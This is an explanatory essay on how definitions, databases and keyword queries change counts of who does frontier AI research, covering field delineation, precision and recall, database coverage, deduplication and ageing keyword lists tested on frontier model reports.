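# How definitions of AI research change the count of who is doing frontier AI work

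## What is being counted, and what frontier can mean

Bibliometrics is the study of research through its publications. An analyst gathers the papers in a field, credits each one to its authors' institutions, and adds up the credit by country, company or university. In artificial intelligence (AI), the result is usually a ranking, such as countries ordered by their number of AI papers or their share of the most cited ones. Policymakers read these rankings as evidence of who leads.

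Counts of AI research are based on bibliographic records, the entries that databases keep for each publication. A full record holds the title, abstract, year, authors' names and affiliations (the institutions they give on the paper), works cited, often keywords, and a permanent code called a digital object identifier. Most databases also count how often later papers cite the publication. In *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) merged three databases for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and found that even the publication year of a single article could differ between them. They treated entries as the same article when at least three fields matched.

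Bibliographic records have no standard field that marks a paper as AI research. Databases mostly describe papers by traditional disciplines such as biology or computer science, according to *New features*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), CSET's public data project. Somebody therefore has to decide which papers belong, a step bibliometricians call field delineation. Zitt, Lelu and colleagues (2019), in *Bibliometric delineation of scientific fields*, write that there is no ground truth for where a scientific field ends. They describe delineation as a decision that sponsors, scientists and bibliometricians reach together, sometimes by negotiation.

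AI is an especially hard field to define. The AI Index (2021), an annual report on the field, gave two reasons. AI has applications in many areas, from robotics to healthcare, and it borrows methods from statistics, logic, neuroscience, game theory and other disciplines. It is therefore unclear where AI research ends and work in these other fields begins.

Analysts use three kinds of method to decide which papers count as AI research. Keyword methods select every paper whose title, abstract or keywords contain a listed term, such as "neural network". The list is easy to start but hard to keep current because researchers' vocabulary changes. Citation-based methods group papers that cite one another densely into research clusters, then count every paper in a cluster if most of the cluster looks like AI. This can capture papers with unusual wording or in other languages, though a cluster need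 not match any topic a person would name. Classification-based methods use a subject category, or a label from a model trained on examples to recognize AI papers. Zitt and colleagues group the methods similarly and add that people combine them in practice.

### Scoring a selection

Three numbers describe how well a method works. Suppose a corpus (the whole set of documents an analyst draws from) contains 100 AI papers. A keyword search selects 80 papers, and 60 of those are about AI.

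Precision is the share of selected papers that belong to the field: 60 out of 80, or 75 percent. Recall is the share of the field's papers that the search found: 60 out of 100, or 60 percent. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean, twice their product divided by their sum:

F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a search can't get a high score by doing well on only one. If a search selected every paper in a corpus of 10,000, recall would be perfect, precision would be 1 percent, and F1 would be about 0.02.

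The total in this example, 80 against a true 100, makes the search look more accurate than it is, because the 20 wrongly included papers partly offset the 40 missing ones. If the search had returned 100 papers with the same 60 correct, the total would have been exactly right even though two fifths of the papers were wrong. These errors do little harm while the analyst reports only a total. They can do a lot of harm once the analyst splits the total by country, because the missing papers and the wrong ones may come from different countries.

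All of these scores also require a set of papers whose correct labels are known. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, reported 89 percent precision and 87 percent recall, an F1 of 88 percent, for a CSET classifier. They tested it on arXiv, a preprint server where authors tag their papers by subject and volunteer editors check the tags, so a label counted as correct if it agreed with arXiv's tags. Nobody had such labels for CSET's full corpus of about 72 million publications, so the researchers could not compute precision or recall for it.

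### Three questions that sound like one

"Who is doing frontier AI work?" can be read in at least three ways, and an analyst who doesn't choose one will probably answer whichever version is easiest to answer with the available data.

The broadest count covers AI research in general, which includes everyone who develops or studies AI methods and, under some definitions, everyone who applies them. Schoeberl and colleagues found between 1.7 and 2.7 million AI papers from 2010 onwards, depending on the counting method.

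A much narrower count would cover only research that advances the most capable general models, which can write, code and reason across many subjects. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It used a language model to pick out papers on the development of large language models and found 58,764 since 2010. That is about 2 percent of the larger general counts, though this is a rough comparison because the corpus changed between them. The count is still too broad, since it would presumably include a paper about a small language model for one university's library.

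Another question is which organisations train the most capable models. Answering it requires counting companies and models, and papers are at best indirect evidence.

Frontier developers, frontier research and AI research overlap, but they don't nest inside one another. A university group that has never trained a large model can invent a training technique that every leading company adopts. A leading company can publish hundreds of papers with no bearing on its main models. A classifier may also not label some research that matters to those models as AI research, as one of the cases below illustrates. *Definition of the research and innovation field of "Artificial Intelligence"* (Beckert and Kroll, 2024) begins from the mismatch this produces: China had led for years in AI papers and citations, while most observers thought the main innovations were coming from the United States.

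Much of the research on the most capable models is also never published. In late 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research inside the developer Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Anthropic itself writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world currently can't see what happens inside AI labs. If developers hold back the findings most useful to their rivals, the published record is least complete for the frontier work that this count is meant to cover.

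### Stand-ins for "frontier"

The record has no field for "frontier" either. In the ordinary sense, given in *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), a frontier model is a general-purpose system that matches or exceeds the most capable models in use, so last year's frontier model may no longer qualify. Analysts use substitutes, five of which are common.

**Top-cited papers.** Murdick and colleagues took the most cited 1 percent of each year's AI articles and treated a country's share of them as a sign of leadership. They called this a "simple, imperfect approximation" and conceded that the cut-off was somewhat arbitrary. It also isn't neutral, since a lower bar gave authors at Chinese institutions a larger share. New work does badly on this measure because citations take time to arrive, and unpublished work does not register. What worries me less often gets mentioned

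 first, and that is the delay. The bigger trouble is what the measure lets in. Gao and Wang (2023), in *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*, examined 74.6 million publications and found that in most disciplines papers mentioning AI terms were more likely than others to be among the most cited. A list of top-cited AI papers can therefore fill up with successful applications.

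**Leading conferences.** AI researchers publish much of their best work at a few selective conferences, so Schoeberl and colleagues used 88,305 papers from them to represent the forefront of the field. About 45 percent of these papers had an author at a US institution, and 25 percent had an author at a Chinese one. Among all AI papers in CSET's corpus, the US figure was 13 to 14 percent and the Chinese figure was 35 to 44 percent. The conference set includes some papers on unexpected subjects, such as one that measures trade on Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace. It also leaves out developers that have stopped submitting papers, however good their models are.

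**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Data on AI Models* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released. Two of Epoch AI's other labels are easily confused with this one. "Large-scale" models took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, and "notable" models qualify through citations, cost, number of users, benchmark results or historical importance. An older version of the frontier definition included only the top five. For a comparison of China with the rest of the world, Epoch AI used a separate top ten for each, so a model could be at China's frontier without being near the world's.

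Compute is an attractive measure because it doesn't depend on published papers, and lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have written it into their definitions. But it makes efficient developers look smaller than they are. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) adds that outsiders had generally overestimated training compute, which the big labs keep secret for competitive reasons.

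**Benchmark performance.** Testing what models can do seems more direct. Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single index, and in November 2025 it gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4. With a range that wide, models a point or two apart are hard to rank. More fundamentally, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark scores are related to capability but aren't the same thing, and that no available scale has equal steps. This seems to weaken claims about how far ahead someone is more than claims about who is ahead. Outsiders also can't test a model that its developer hasn't released.

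A developer can measure its models before they are finished. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss does not capture what reinforcement learning adds in the later stage, and Kaplan notes that labs rarely share such data.

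The last option is to list the companies everyone agrees are leaders and count what they do. This is often fine for a quick answer. But it can't identify newcomers, because the analyst decides who leads before looking at any data. It also counts a company's work on advertising or weather the same as work on its best model.

### Five hard cases

A hospital study might use random forests, a method in which many simple decision trees vote, to predict which patients will return within a month. Whether it is AI research depends on whether the definition includes work that only applies AI. That choice affects many papers, since Gao and Wang found that about 40 percent of AI papers outside computer science were written by specialists in the discipline concerned, without computer scientists as coauthors. Someone tracking AI's spread through medicine needs to include the hospital study, but it is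 irrelevant to someone tracking the most capable general models, even if it gathers enough citations to rank in the top 1 percent.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of proteins, is harder to dismiss because it is clearly both AI and important. It would be at the frontier of some field whether judged by citations, benchmark results or a list of named labs. But it does not write, code or converse, so an analyst asking about general models should leave it out, while one asking about AI in biology might put it first. Microsoft's academic database filed the AlphaFold paper under "biological system".

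Some research that advances general models may fall outside "AI research" altogether. One example is a paper on faster chip code, meaning software that gets more useful arithmetic per second out of the processors on which models train. This could matter directly to frontier developers, since it makes every training run cheaper, but the paper's abstract may mention only memory and scheduling. When Schoeberl and colleagues trained their classifier, they counted six of arXiv's 40 computer science categories as AI, including machine learning, computer vision and robotics. They used papers filed only under other categories as examples of non-AI research. The choices in Aiken and colleagues' system were language model development, chip design and fabrication, or neither, and code for an existing chip fits none of them comfortably.

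By contrast, almost any method will count an interpretability paper, which tries to work out what happens inside a trained network, as AI research. The dispute is over whether it advances the models or only helps people understand and control them, and it may do both. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to draw this kind of line in a proposal to limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. They think the line is too fuzzy for a perfect rule, so they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up progress. A funder trying to find safety researchers would have reason to err the other way and count borderline work as safety work.

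A system card describes a developer's new model, its tests and its risks, and may be the best public evidence about a frontier model. If the company only posts it on its website, it may have no bibliographic record, conference or reliable citation count, so an analyst who counts only papers may miss it. A list of models can still include the model. To enter a model in its database, Epoch AI requires reliable documentation that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning, and the model must have a component that learns and must actually have been trained. None of that requires a paper, and the database includes an early neural learning machine that has no paper of its own. But a model must also pass at least one test of notability, such as citations, training cost or benchmark results. Epoch AI excludes *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, a study of how performance changes with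 scale, because it passes none of these tests. It is not highly cited, its models used little compute, and it did not try for record results. An analyst who counts only models will therefore miss this study, even though research on scaling could help someone build a better general model.

### A working definition

Murdick and colleagues proposed three principles for defining AI. The definition should draw on the judgement of a large group of skilled practitioners, collected continuously or at regular intervals. It should divide AI into sub-areas, each with its own methods or tasks and an active research community. It should also link AI and each sub-area to concrete examples, at first articles and eventually patents and products.

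Experts disagree at the edges of the field, and combining many people's judgements evens out individual quirks. Those judgements need updating as concepts change. People can agree on a plain-language definition and still sort the same papers differently, which examples help to prevent. Counting sub-areas separately is useful because their results differ. By share of top-cited papers, China passed the United States in 2018 for AI as a whole, in 2017 for computer vision and in 2019 for robotics. It had not done so in natural language processing, the branch from which today's general models grew, by the time the data ended in 2019.

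The principles help much less with "frontier", because they define the subject matter of AI and don't address how capable a model is. Examples drawn from articles also cannot represent unpublished work. Someone also has to choose the crowd. CSET used arXiv authors and moderators, and Murdick and colleagues accept that people could reasonably object to that choice.

A more basic objection is that no single definition suits every question. Murdick and colleagues agree, and recommend a method that analysts can adapt to the policy question. Beckert and Kroll give a good reason for this flexibility. They regard large language models as the most advanced area of AI research, but argue that older approaches also contribute to progress and deserve weight when comparing countries. A definition fitted to language models would leave out that older work, while one broad enough to include it would make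 language model research hard to distinguish in the count.

Counts based on tailored definitions are hard to compare, and an analyst who tries several definitions can, without being dishonest, settle on the one whose answer looks right. Publishing the method helps somewhat. The AI Index asked for this in 2021, in a report whose own AI paper counts came from the publisher Elsevier, which had chosen the keywords and counted the papers without the Index's involvement. A stronger safeguard is to write the question down before running any search, including which of the three meanings it has and whether a wrong inclusion or a wrong omission would be worse.

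## Choosing a database of research

The choice of database can determine much of the count before anyone has defined AI, because no keyword list or classifier can find a paper that the database doesn't hold. Schoeberl and colleagues compared authors' countries across their collections, for papers on every subject. On arXiv, 25 percent of papers had an author at a US institution and 9 percent had an author at a Chinese one. In CSET's merged corpus, which then included a large Chinese-language database, the US figure was 13 percent and the Chinese figure 39 percent. Part of the difference between the databases comes from subject matter, because arXiv is mostly physics, mathematics and computer science. About a third of arXiv papers also had no known country.

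### What the databases hold

Web of Science, owned by Clarivate, and Scopus, owned by Elsevier, are selective. People choose which journals and conference series to include, and the databases then index their articles. OpenAlex, a free database, instead indexes individual works first, then links each one to a journal or conference. Its records come from agencies such as Crossref and DataCite, where publishers register new work, and from institutional and national repositories, according to OpenAlex's *How it's built*. Dimensions, from Digital Science, is similarly broad. China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) is a major database of Chinese-language research.

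| Database | Journals | Conference papers | Preprints and technical reports | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | Selected | Selected series | Preprints kept apart from the core collection; few reports | Mostly English |
| Scopus | Selected | Selected series | Preprints kept apart from the main index; few reports | Mostly English |
| Dimensions | Broad | Broad | Many preprints, some reports | Mostly English |
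| OpenAlex | Broad | Broad | Yes, if registered or in a repository | Many languages |
| arXiv | If authors upload a copy | If authors upload a copy | Mainly preprints, some reports | 99 percent English |
| CNKI | Chinese journals | Chinese conferences | Theses rather than preprints | Mostly Chinese |

For AI, coverage of conference papers and preprints matters most. A report that a company posts only on its own website is usually missing from all six databases.

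Broad coverage makes a database's records messier. OpenAlex merged 27,728 duplicate records of journals and other venues in two weeks of cleaning. Many of the duplicates existed because the same journal appeared under an old name, a translated name or a slightly different spelling. Before the merge, an analyst who selected papers by venue could have picked one version of a journal's name and missed every paper filed under another.

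In 2020, Murdick and colleagues measured how the choice of database affects the count of AI articles. They ran CSET's classifier over three databases combined, using English-language articles from 2010 to 2019 that had a title and an abstract, and found 1.73 million AI articles. Microsoft Academic Graph, a free database that Microsoft then maintained, held 90 percent of them but lacked more than 171,000. Dimensions held 65 percent and Web of Science 48 percent. Someone with access only to Web of Science would have missed more than half of these articles, however good their method of identifying AI research was.

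These percentages overstate the coverage of all three databases. They are shares of the articles found in at least one of the three, so they don't account for articles that all three lack or articles published only in Chinese.

Databases also give different citation counts for the same article. Web of Science had a lower count than Microsoft Academic Graph for 75 percent of the AI articles in both, and a higher one for 20 percent. A database counts a citation only if it includes the citing paper, so a smaller database tends to miss more citations. Murdick and colleagues therefore used the highest count available for each article, and noted that using the lowest would have changed the results by country. When they used one database at a time, the dates when China, the EU and the United States overtook one another in top-cited papers differed by one to three years.

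When two published counts disagree, the database may be only part of the reason. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, used Web of Science and found that researchers at Chinese institutions had produced more highly cited machine learning papers than those at US institutions, and about as many in natural language processing. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* repeated the comparison with the merged corpus for 2018 to 2022 and found the United States ahead in both fields. But the two teams also differed in how they selected papers and divided credit between countries, and they calculated citation ranks within different sets of papers, so their results don't show how much of the reversal came from the database.

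Simple arithmetic can sometimes rule out the database as the main reason two counts differ. Digital Science's chief executive, Daniel Hook, counted 60,000 AI publications in Dimensions for 2024, according to UKSG's *New report shows China dominates in AI research*. The 2026 AI Index, using OpenAlex, reached about 258,000 by the end of the decade it covered, the news site iAfrica reported. But Murdick and colleagues found 1.12 million AI articles in Dimensions for 2010 to 2019, an average of about 112,000 a year. Hook's lower count can't be due to a shortage of AI papers in Dimensions, so most of the gap probably comes from how each team defined AI.

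### After Microsoft Academic Graph

Microsoft discontinued its database, and OpenAlex adopted the final version in 2021. Many counts that policymakers see, including those of the AI Index and the OECD, now depend on OpenAlex. The 90 percent figure doesn't apply to OpenAlex, because it has gathered its own records since then and the competing databases have changed too.

Recent evidence on how well databases cover machine learning conferences is encouraging, but it mostly concerns Semantic Scholar, another free database. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) searched Semantic Scholar for 60,406 long papers from seven leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 and found 99.3 percent of them. It used OpenAlex only to look for the rest, so the result shows very little about how many of the 60,406 papers OpenAlex contains.

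An analyst who used only arXiv would miss more papers. At NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three of the most prestigious machine learning conferences, 79 to 84 percent of the papers that Semantic Scholar listed for 2022 to 2024 had an arXiv identifier, depending on the conference and year (*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, 2026). Roughly one paper in five was therefore missing from arXiv, or was there without a link to the conference version.

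A database can also list a paper without its abstract, which leaves a keyword search or classifier with little more than a title. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) reports that 45.5 percent of works in OpenAlex's May 2024 release had no English abstract. Some had an abstract only in another language, and some were tables of contents or advertisements that never had one. Articles in Elsevier and Springer Nature journals also lacked abstracts unless they were open access. These gaps probably make applied work in subscription journals, such as hospital studies, harder to find than research on general models, which tends to appear at conferences or on arXiv with freely available abstracts.

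### Papers in Chinese

CSET added CNKI to its merged corpus because the other sources were mostly in English. CSET's *Counting AI Research* then compared publication trends with and without CNKI, because including Chinese-language work could change the results.

The effect can be large for particular institutions. CSET found that authors at China's Ministry of Public Security published more AI papers in Chinese than in English between 2010 and 2020. Someone studying police use of AI through a mainly English database would have seen less than half of that work.

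Excluding CNKI could lose far more papers than searching only English text. Among the AI papers that Schoeberl and colleagues found by keyword, 96 percent had an English title or abstract and 26 percent had a Chinese one, so at least 22 percent had both. Searching only English text would have missed only about 4 percent of these papers. Excluding CNKI removes every paper that appears in no other database, even if it has an English abstract.

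CSET has since had to do without it. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the merged corpus, ETO and many other organisations outside China have lost access to some Chinese sources. The corpus now combines OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, arXiv, the machine learning site Papers with Code and the commercial database The Lens. ETO advises particular caution with any figure about Chinese organisations, funders or authors.

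I worry about this less for frontier research than for AI research in general. Authors at Chinese institutions already appear on a quarter of the leading conference papers, which are nearly all in English. The missing journals matter more to someone measuring how widely Chinese engineers, doctors or police use AI.

### When the source changes

A change in the database can look like a change in the field. In mid-April 2026, Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2026) charted CSET's yearly counts of English- and Chinese-language publications, including books and theses. By the end of the month its replacement, Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), covered only papers with an English title or abstract and carried a warning that many Chinese journals were missing. Suppose Chinese institutions publish 1,000 AI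 papers in a year, 400 of them only in domestic journals, and US institutions publish 500. Switching to a database that omits those journals would reduce China's measured lead from 2:1 to 1.2:1.

Some changes in OpenAlex data also do not reflect real changes in research output. The data show a drop in 2024, which the OECD's *OpenAlex Methodological note* attributes to changes in data processing and availability. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses OECD data downloaded in late 2025 for one part of its analysis and in early 2026 for another, and cautions that values for the same year can differ between the two.

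Counts for the most recent years are unreliable because records arrive late. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) ends its publication trends at 2023 for this reason. ETO's rule of thumb is that the latest two years may be materially incomplete, so a drop in those years is weak evidence that research has slowed.

The problem with arXiv is its growth. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. Submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years and again over the next two. Submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled, according to 闻乐 (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

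I don't think the sixfold rise in submissions means there is six times as much AI research. AI tools have made papers quicker to produce, and arXiv's staff complain of thin papers and of "salami" papers, in which authors split one study into several. Authors may also be more willing to tag their work as AI than they were. The submission figures don't show how much each of these contributed.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv temporarily limited each submitter to two papers a month across all subjects. Rejected papers count toward the limit. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too little to judge the cap by, but it could distort later comparisons between groups, because a large laboratory can spread its papers over many submitters and a prolific researcher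 working alone can't. In computer science, moderators also no longer use their discretion to admit review articles and position papers that lack prior peer review, The Decoder reports. If arXiv's AI count levels off in 2027, these rules will be one of the first explanations to check.

### Choosing and merging

The best way to choose a database is to test it on papers that certainly belong. An analyst interested in general models could list the main papers from last year's leading machine learning conferences, add some influential preprints and look them all up. Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex, supplemented by arXiv, seems a reasonable starting point, but Web of Science alone does not. For AI in medicine, where journals matter more, Web of Science or Scopus might work well, and the analyst could check by looking up known hospital studies. Breaking the missing papers down by country also helps,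 because a database that lacks a tenth of every country's papers distorts a ranking less than one that lacks a third of one country's.

An analyst measuring a trend should save a dated copy of the data, leave out the latest two years, and recalculate the whole series if the source changes. Combining old years from one source with new years from another can create the false jumps described above.

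Murdick and colleagues recommend combining databases, and their 171,000 extra articles are a good reason to do so. But combining databases also brings in duplicates, because one paper may appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article. Unmerged copies inflate the total and can split a paper's citations between two records, leaving neither with enough to reach the top 1 percent.

ETO's current procedure first removes accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts. It then treats two records as the same article if they match on at least two of title, abstract, references and digital object identifier. One match is enough if the year or the authors' last names are also the same. Records from the same year with almost identical titles and abstracts count as duplicates too. ETO chose these rules after testing variants on pairs of records that people had judged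 to be the same or different.

This is looser than CSET's 2020 rule, which required three matching fields, and would now merge two different papers that share a title and year. ETO reduces this risk by excluding from matching any record whose title, abstract or identifier occurs more than ten times. This handles common titles like "Introduction" but not a title that only two papers share.

The opposite mistake is to count two versions of the same paper as separate papers. If authors rename a preprint and rewrite its abstract and references before the conference, the two versions may have too little in common to match. A paper with a Chinese title in one database and an English title in another is also harder to match. Unmatched preprints would probably inflate the US count more than the Chinese one, given who posts on arXiv, while unmatched translations would inflate China's. Checking a few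 hundred matches and near-matches by hand, with preprints and translated papers sampled separately, would give some idea of which way the count is biased.

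## Selecting AI papers by keywords

A keyword search is the quickest way to find the AI papers in a corpus. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the terms.

Sjögårde (2022) reviewed earlier studies for a project at Karolinska Institutet, a Swedish medical university, and found several that had searched only for "artificial intelligence". That search misses a paper that uses random forests but never mentions AI. Another team had compiled 313 terms for a study of AI in brain research. Sjögårde started from those, but he and an AI expert judged many of them not specific enough, including "big data" and "information retrieval", and the final list had about 60. He acknowledged that the rejected terms might have worked well enough in the original study, because how specific a term is depends on what else is in the corpus.

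### Building a query

In *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021) describe their procedure in enough detail for others to copy. They worked in early 2020 with the science and social science journals in Web of Science.

The team first collected benchmark papers, which almost certainly belong to the field, to identify its vocabulary. A search for "artificial intelligence" returned 24,807 records, many about applying AI in a particular industry. The team kept the 9,422 records in eight computer science and robotics categories, read their titles and abstracts, and removed another 818 that were about applications. To the remaining 8,604 they added 32,640 records from 19 specialist journals, such as *Machine Learning* and *Neurocomputing*. They left out *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* because it concentrates on applications.

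The team took its candidate terms from the benchmark papers. Web of Science records can include keywords the authors chose and "Keywords Plus", which the database generates from the titles of the works a paper cites. The team counted both kinds, dropped any keyword that appeared fewer than three times, and removed vague ones such as "system" and "design". After looking up what the rest meant, they had 214 candidates.

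Nine of these terms often appeared alongside "artificial intelligence", so the team added them to it to form a core query of ten terms. The nine were "neural net", "machine learning", "expert system", "natural language processing", "deep learning", "reinforcement learning", "learning algorithm", "supervised learning" and "intelligent agent". The query also used wildcards, symbols that stand for missing letters, to match variants such as "unsupervised learning" and "neural networks".

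That left 204 candidates to judge. For each one, let A be the set of articles that match the core query and B the set of articles that contain the candidate term. The hit ratio is the share of B that the core query also finds:

hit ratio = |A ∩ B| / |B|

Without reading any abstracts, the team accepted a candidate term if the ratio was 70 percent or more and rejected it if the ratio was 30 percent or less. For ratios in between, they read 25 randomly chosen abstracts from articles that contained the term but did not match the core query, and kept the term if more than half were about AI. They sampled only these articles because the core query would find the others even without the term.

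Of the terms tested, 28 passed automatically and 92 failed automatically. The other 84 needed reading, and 61 of them passed. The final query combines the core terms with the 89 terms that passed. It also adds every article in Web of Science's artificial intelligence category, so it isn't purely a keyword search.

### Three terms and the cut-offs

"Multiple kernel learning", a technique that combines several measures of how similar two pieces of data are, appeared in 694 articles. The core query found 259 of them, a hit ratio of 37.3 percent. The team read 25 of the other 435, found that all 25 were about AI, and kept the term.

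"Adaptive learning" had a slightly higher ratio, 39.8 percent, with the core query finding 602 of its 1,514 articles. But only 12 of the 25 sampled abstracts were about AI, so the team dropped the term. With one more relevant abstract, they would have kept it. A sample of 25 is too small to decide a case this close, because with 12 relevant abstracts the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 67 percent.

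Including "adaptive learning" would have added at most 912 articles. The terms "feature extraction" and "feature selection", which failed with the same score of 12 out of 25, mattered much more. About 12,100 articles with the first term and 8,600 with the second lay outside the core query. Other parts of the final query would have found some of these, but a single abstract in each sample still determined whether thousands of articles were included.

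The abbreviation "AI" did worst of the three. It appeared in 17,949 articles, and the core query found 3,119 of them (17.4 percent). A directory of acronyms listed 164 meanings for it, 50 of them in science and medicine, including avian influenza, aridity index and active ingredient. More than 10,500 publications in Web of Science used "AI" together with "artificial insemination". Dropping the abbreviation probably lost few relevant papers in 2020, because authors who meant artificial intelligence usually spelled it out somewhere. It may lose more now that authors can write "AI agents" in a title and expect readers to understand.

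A more general weakness of the hit ratio is that it measures resemblance to the core query, not relevance to AI. Of the 14 terms with ratios between 30 and 35 percent, seven passed the reading test, and for three of those, all 25 abstracts were relevant. Some terms below 30 percent would probably have passed too, but the team read no abstracts for them. "Computer vision" was excluded at 28.7 percent, so some 8,100 articles could be found only through other terms or the subject category. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no agreed standard exists for the cut-offs, which they set by judgement and trial and error.

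Accepting keywords automatically risks including irrelevant articles. "Learning model" was accepted without manual review at 72.3 percent and added about 2,200 articles from outside the core query. Education researchers also use the phrase, and the search covered social science journals, so some of these articles are probably about teaching children rather than AI.

The team removed applications from the benchmark papers, but the final count still includes them because the query selects any article that uses the field's vocabulary, such as the hospital study using random forests described earlier. In the team's results for 2011 to 2020, nearly half of the articles were in journals with no computer science or robotics category. Counting only research that develops AI requires a further filter.

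### Four searches of the same articles

To see how much the choice of terms matters, Liu and colleagues ran four published searches on the same Web of Science articles, from 2010 to late May 2020. The largest set of results had 40 times as many articles as the smallest.

| Search | How it selects papers | Articles found |
|---|---|---|
| Gao, Huang and Zhang | The single phrase "artificial intelligence" | 13,310 |
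| Zhou and colleagues | Terms from 23 core papers, expanded by experts | 57,993 |
| Liu and colleagues | Core query, 89 further terms and a subject category | 337,174 |
| World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | About 95 terms from literature, web sources and manual checks | 532,314 |

The search by Zhou and colleagues used a longer list of keywords and returned more than four times as many articles as the single phrase, but it missed more than two-thirds of the articles that the phrase had found.

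The WIPO search found 58 percent more articles than the Liu query, and much of the excess came from general statistical terms. "Logistic regression", "hidden Markov model" and "fuzzy logic" together returned 195,477 articles, mostly in fields such as public health and medicine. Only about 4 percent were in computer science, and a manual check of the medical papers found very few related to AI. Logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, alone appeared in about 178,000 articles, with a hit ratio of 2 percent.

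WIPO designed its search for Scopus, where it confined about 35 of its terms to mathematics, computer science and engineering, a sensible way to handle ambiguous terms. Since the search still returned so many medical papers, either the restriction didn't cover "logistic regression" or it didn't carry over to Web of Science. An analyst who borrows a query should check that its restrictions still work in the new database.

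Without those three terms, WIPO's total would have fallen to roughly 337,000, which is almost exactly the Liu query's total, or somewhat more because some of the articles also match WIPO's other terms. But the two searches would still have selected many different papers, because even with the three terms included, WIPO's results lacked 28 percent of the Liu query's articles, about 94,000.

Liu and colleagues conclude that their query balances precision and recall appropriately. Their case against "logistic regression" as a search term is convincing, but their comparison of searches can't establish that broader conclusion because they had no set of articles with known labels. They could show only where the searches differed and, for the terms they examined, why. They also say the single-phrase search has relatively high precision, but they had found many applied papers when they used the same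 phrase to collect their benchmark. Those papers count as errors under a definition that excludes applications.

### Terms age

CSET's keyword list dates from 2019 and 2020. Schoeberl and colleagues explain that the developers searched for papers containing seed terms such as "machine learning", then looked for other terms in those papers. The developers kept the terms that tended to occur in relevant work and repeated the process. The final list had 104 English terms and 35 Chinese ones.

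The English list is less varied than its length suggests because some entries are redundant. It has separate entries for convolutional, recurrent, feedforward and artificial neural networks, though "neural network" already matches every paper that mentions one of them. The list also includes "handwriting recognition", "self driving car" and three kinds of link clustering, an older way of grouping data. Neither it nor the Liu query includes "language model" or "transformer", the network design on which most of today's leading models are built.

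Neither idea was new in 2020. Researchers had introduced the transformer in 2017, and language models are much older. But both teams looked for terms that were already common in past papers, and this method tends to pick up new vocabulary late. The Liu procedure probably made the delay worse because it drew on journals, and AI researchers often publish new methods at conferences first. The same team read 25 abstracts for each of "chatbot" and "generative model" and dropped both terms because only 8 and 10 abstracts, respectively, were relevant. They rejected "natural language generation" on its hit ratio alone. These decisions were reasonable for the literature of the time, but few people would make them today.

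An ageing keyword list can distort a trend as well as a total. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 papers to 2,000 while the share that a fixed list finds falls from 60 to 40 percent. The count rises from 600 to 800, so a doubling looks like growth of one third. The undercount would be greatest for groups that work on the newest methods, which are often the groups that someone studying the frontier wants to find.

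### Testing the lists on frontier reports

A simple way to check whether old keyword lists have aged is to test whether they find reports on models at or near the frontier. A report counts as found if its title or abstract contains a listed term. The test uses six reports. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) each describe the developer's most capable model at the time. The other four come from Chinese developers: *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) from DeepSeek, *GLM-5* (2026) from Z.ai, and *Kimi K3* (2026) from Moonshot. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes both R1 and Kimi K3 as close to the frontier on popular benchmarks when they came out.

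| Report | CSET's English list | Liu query |
|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Missed | Missed |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Found: "artificial intelligence", "reinforcement learning", "supervised learning" | Found: the same three terms |
| *Gemini 2.5* | Missed | Missed |
| *GLM-5* | Found: "reinforcement learning" | Found: "reinforcement learning" |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Missed | Found only if hyphens count as spaces: "mixture of experts" |
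| *Kimi K3* | Found: "reinforcement learning" | Found: "reinforcement learning" |

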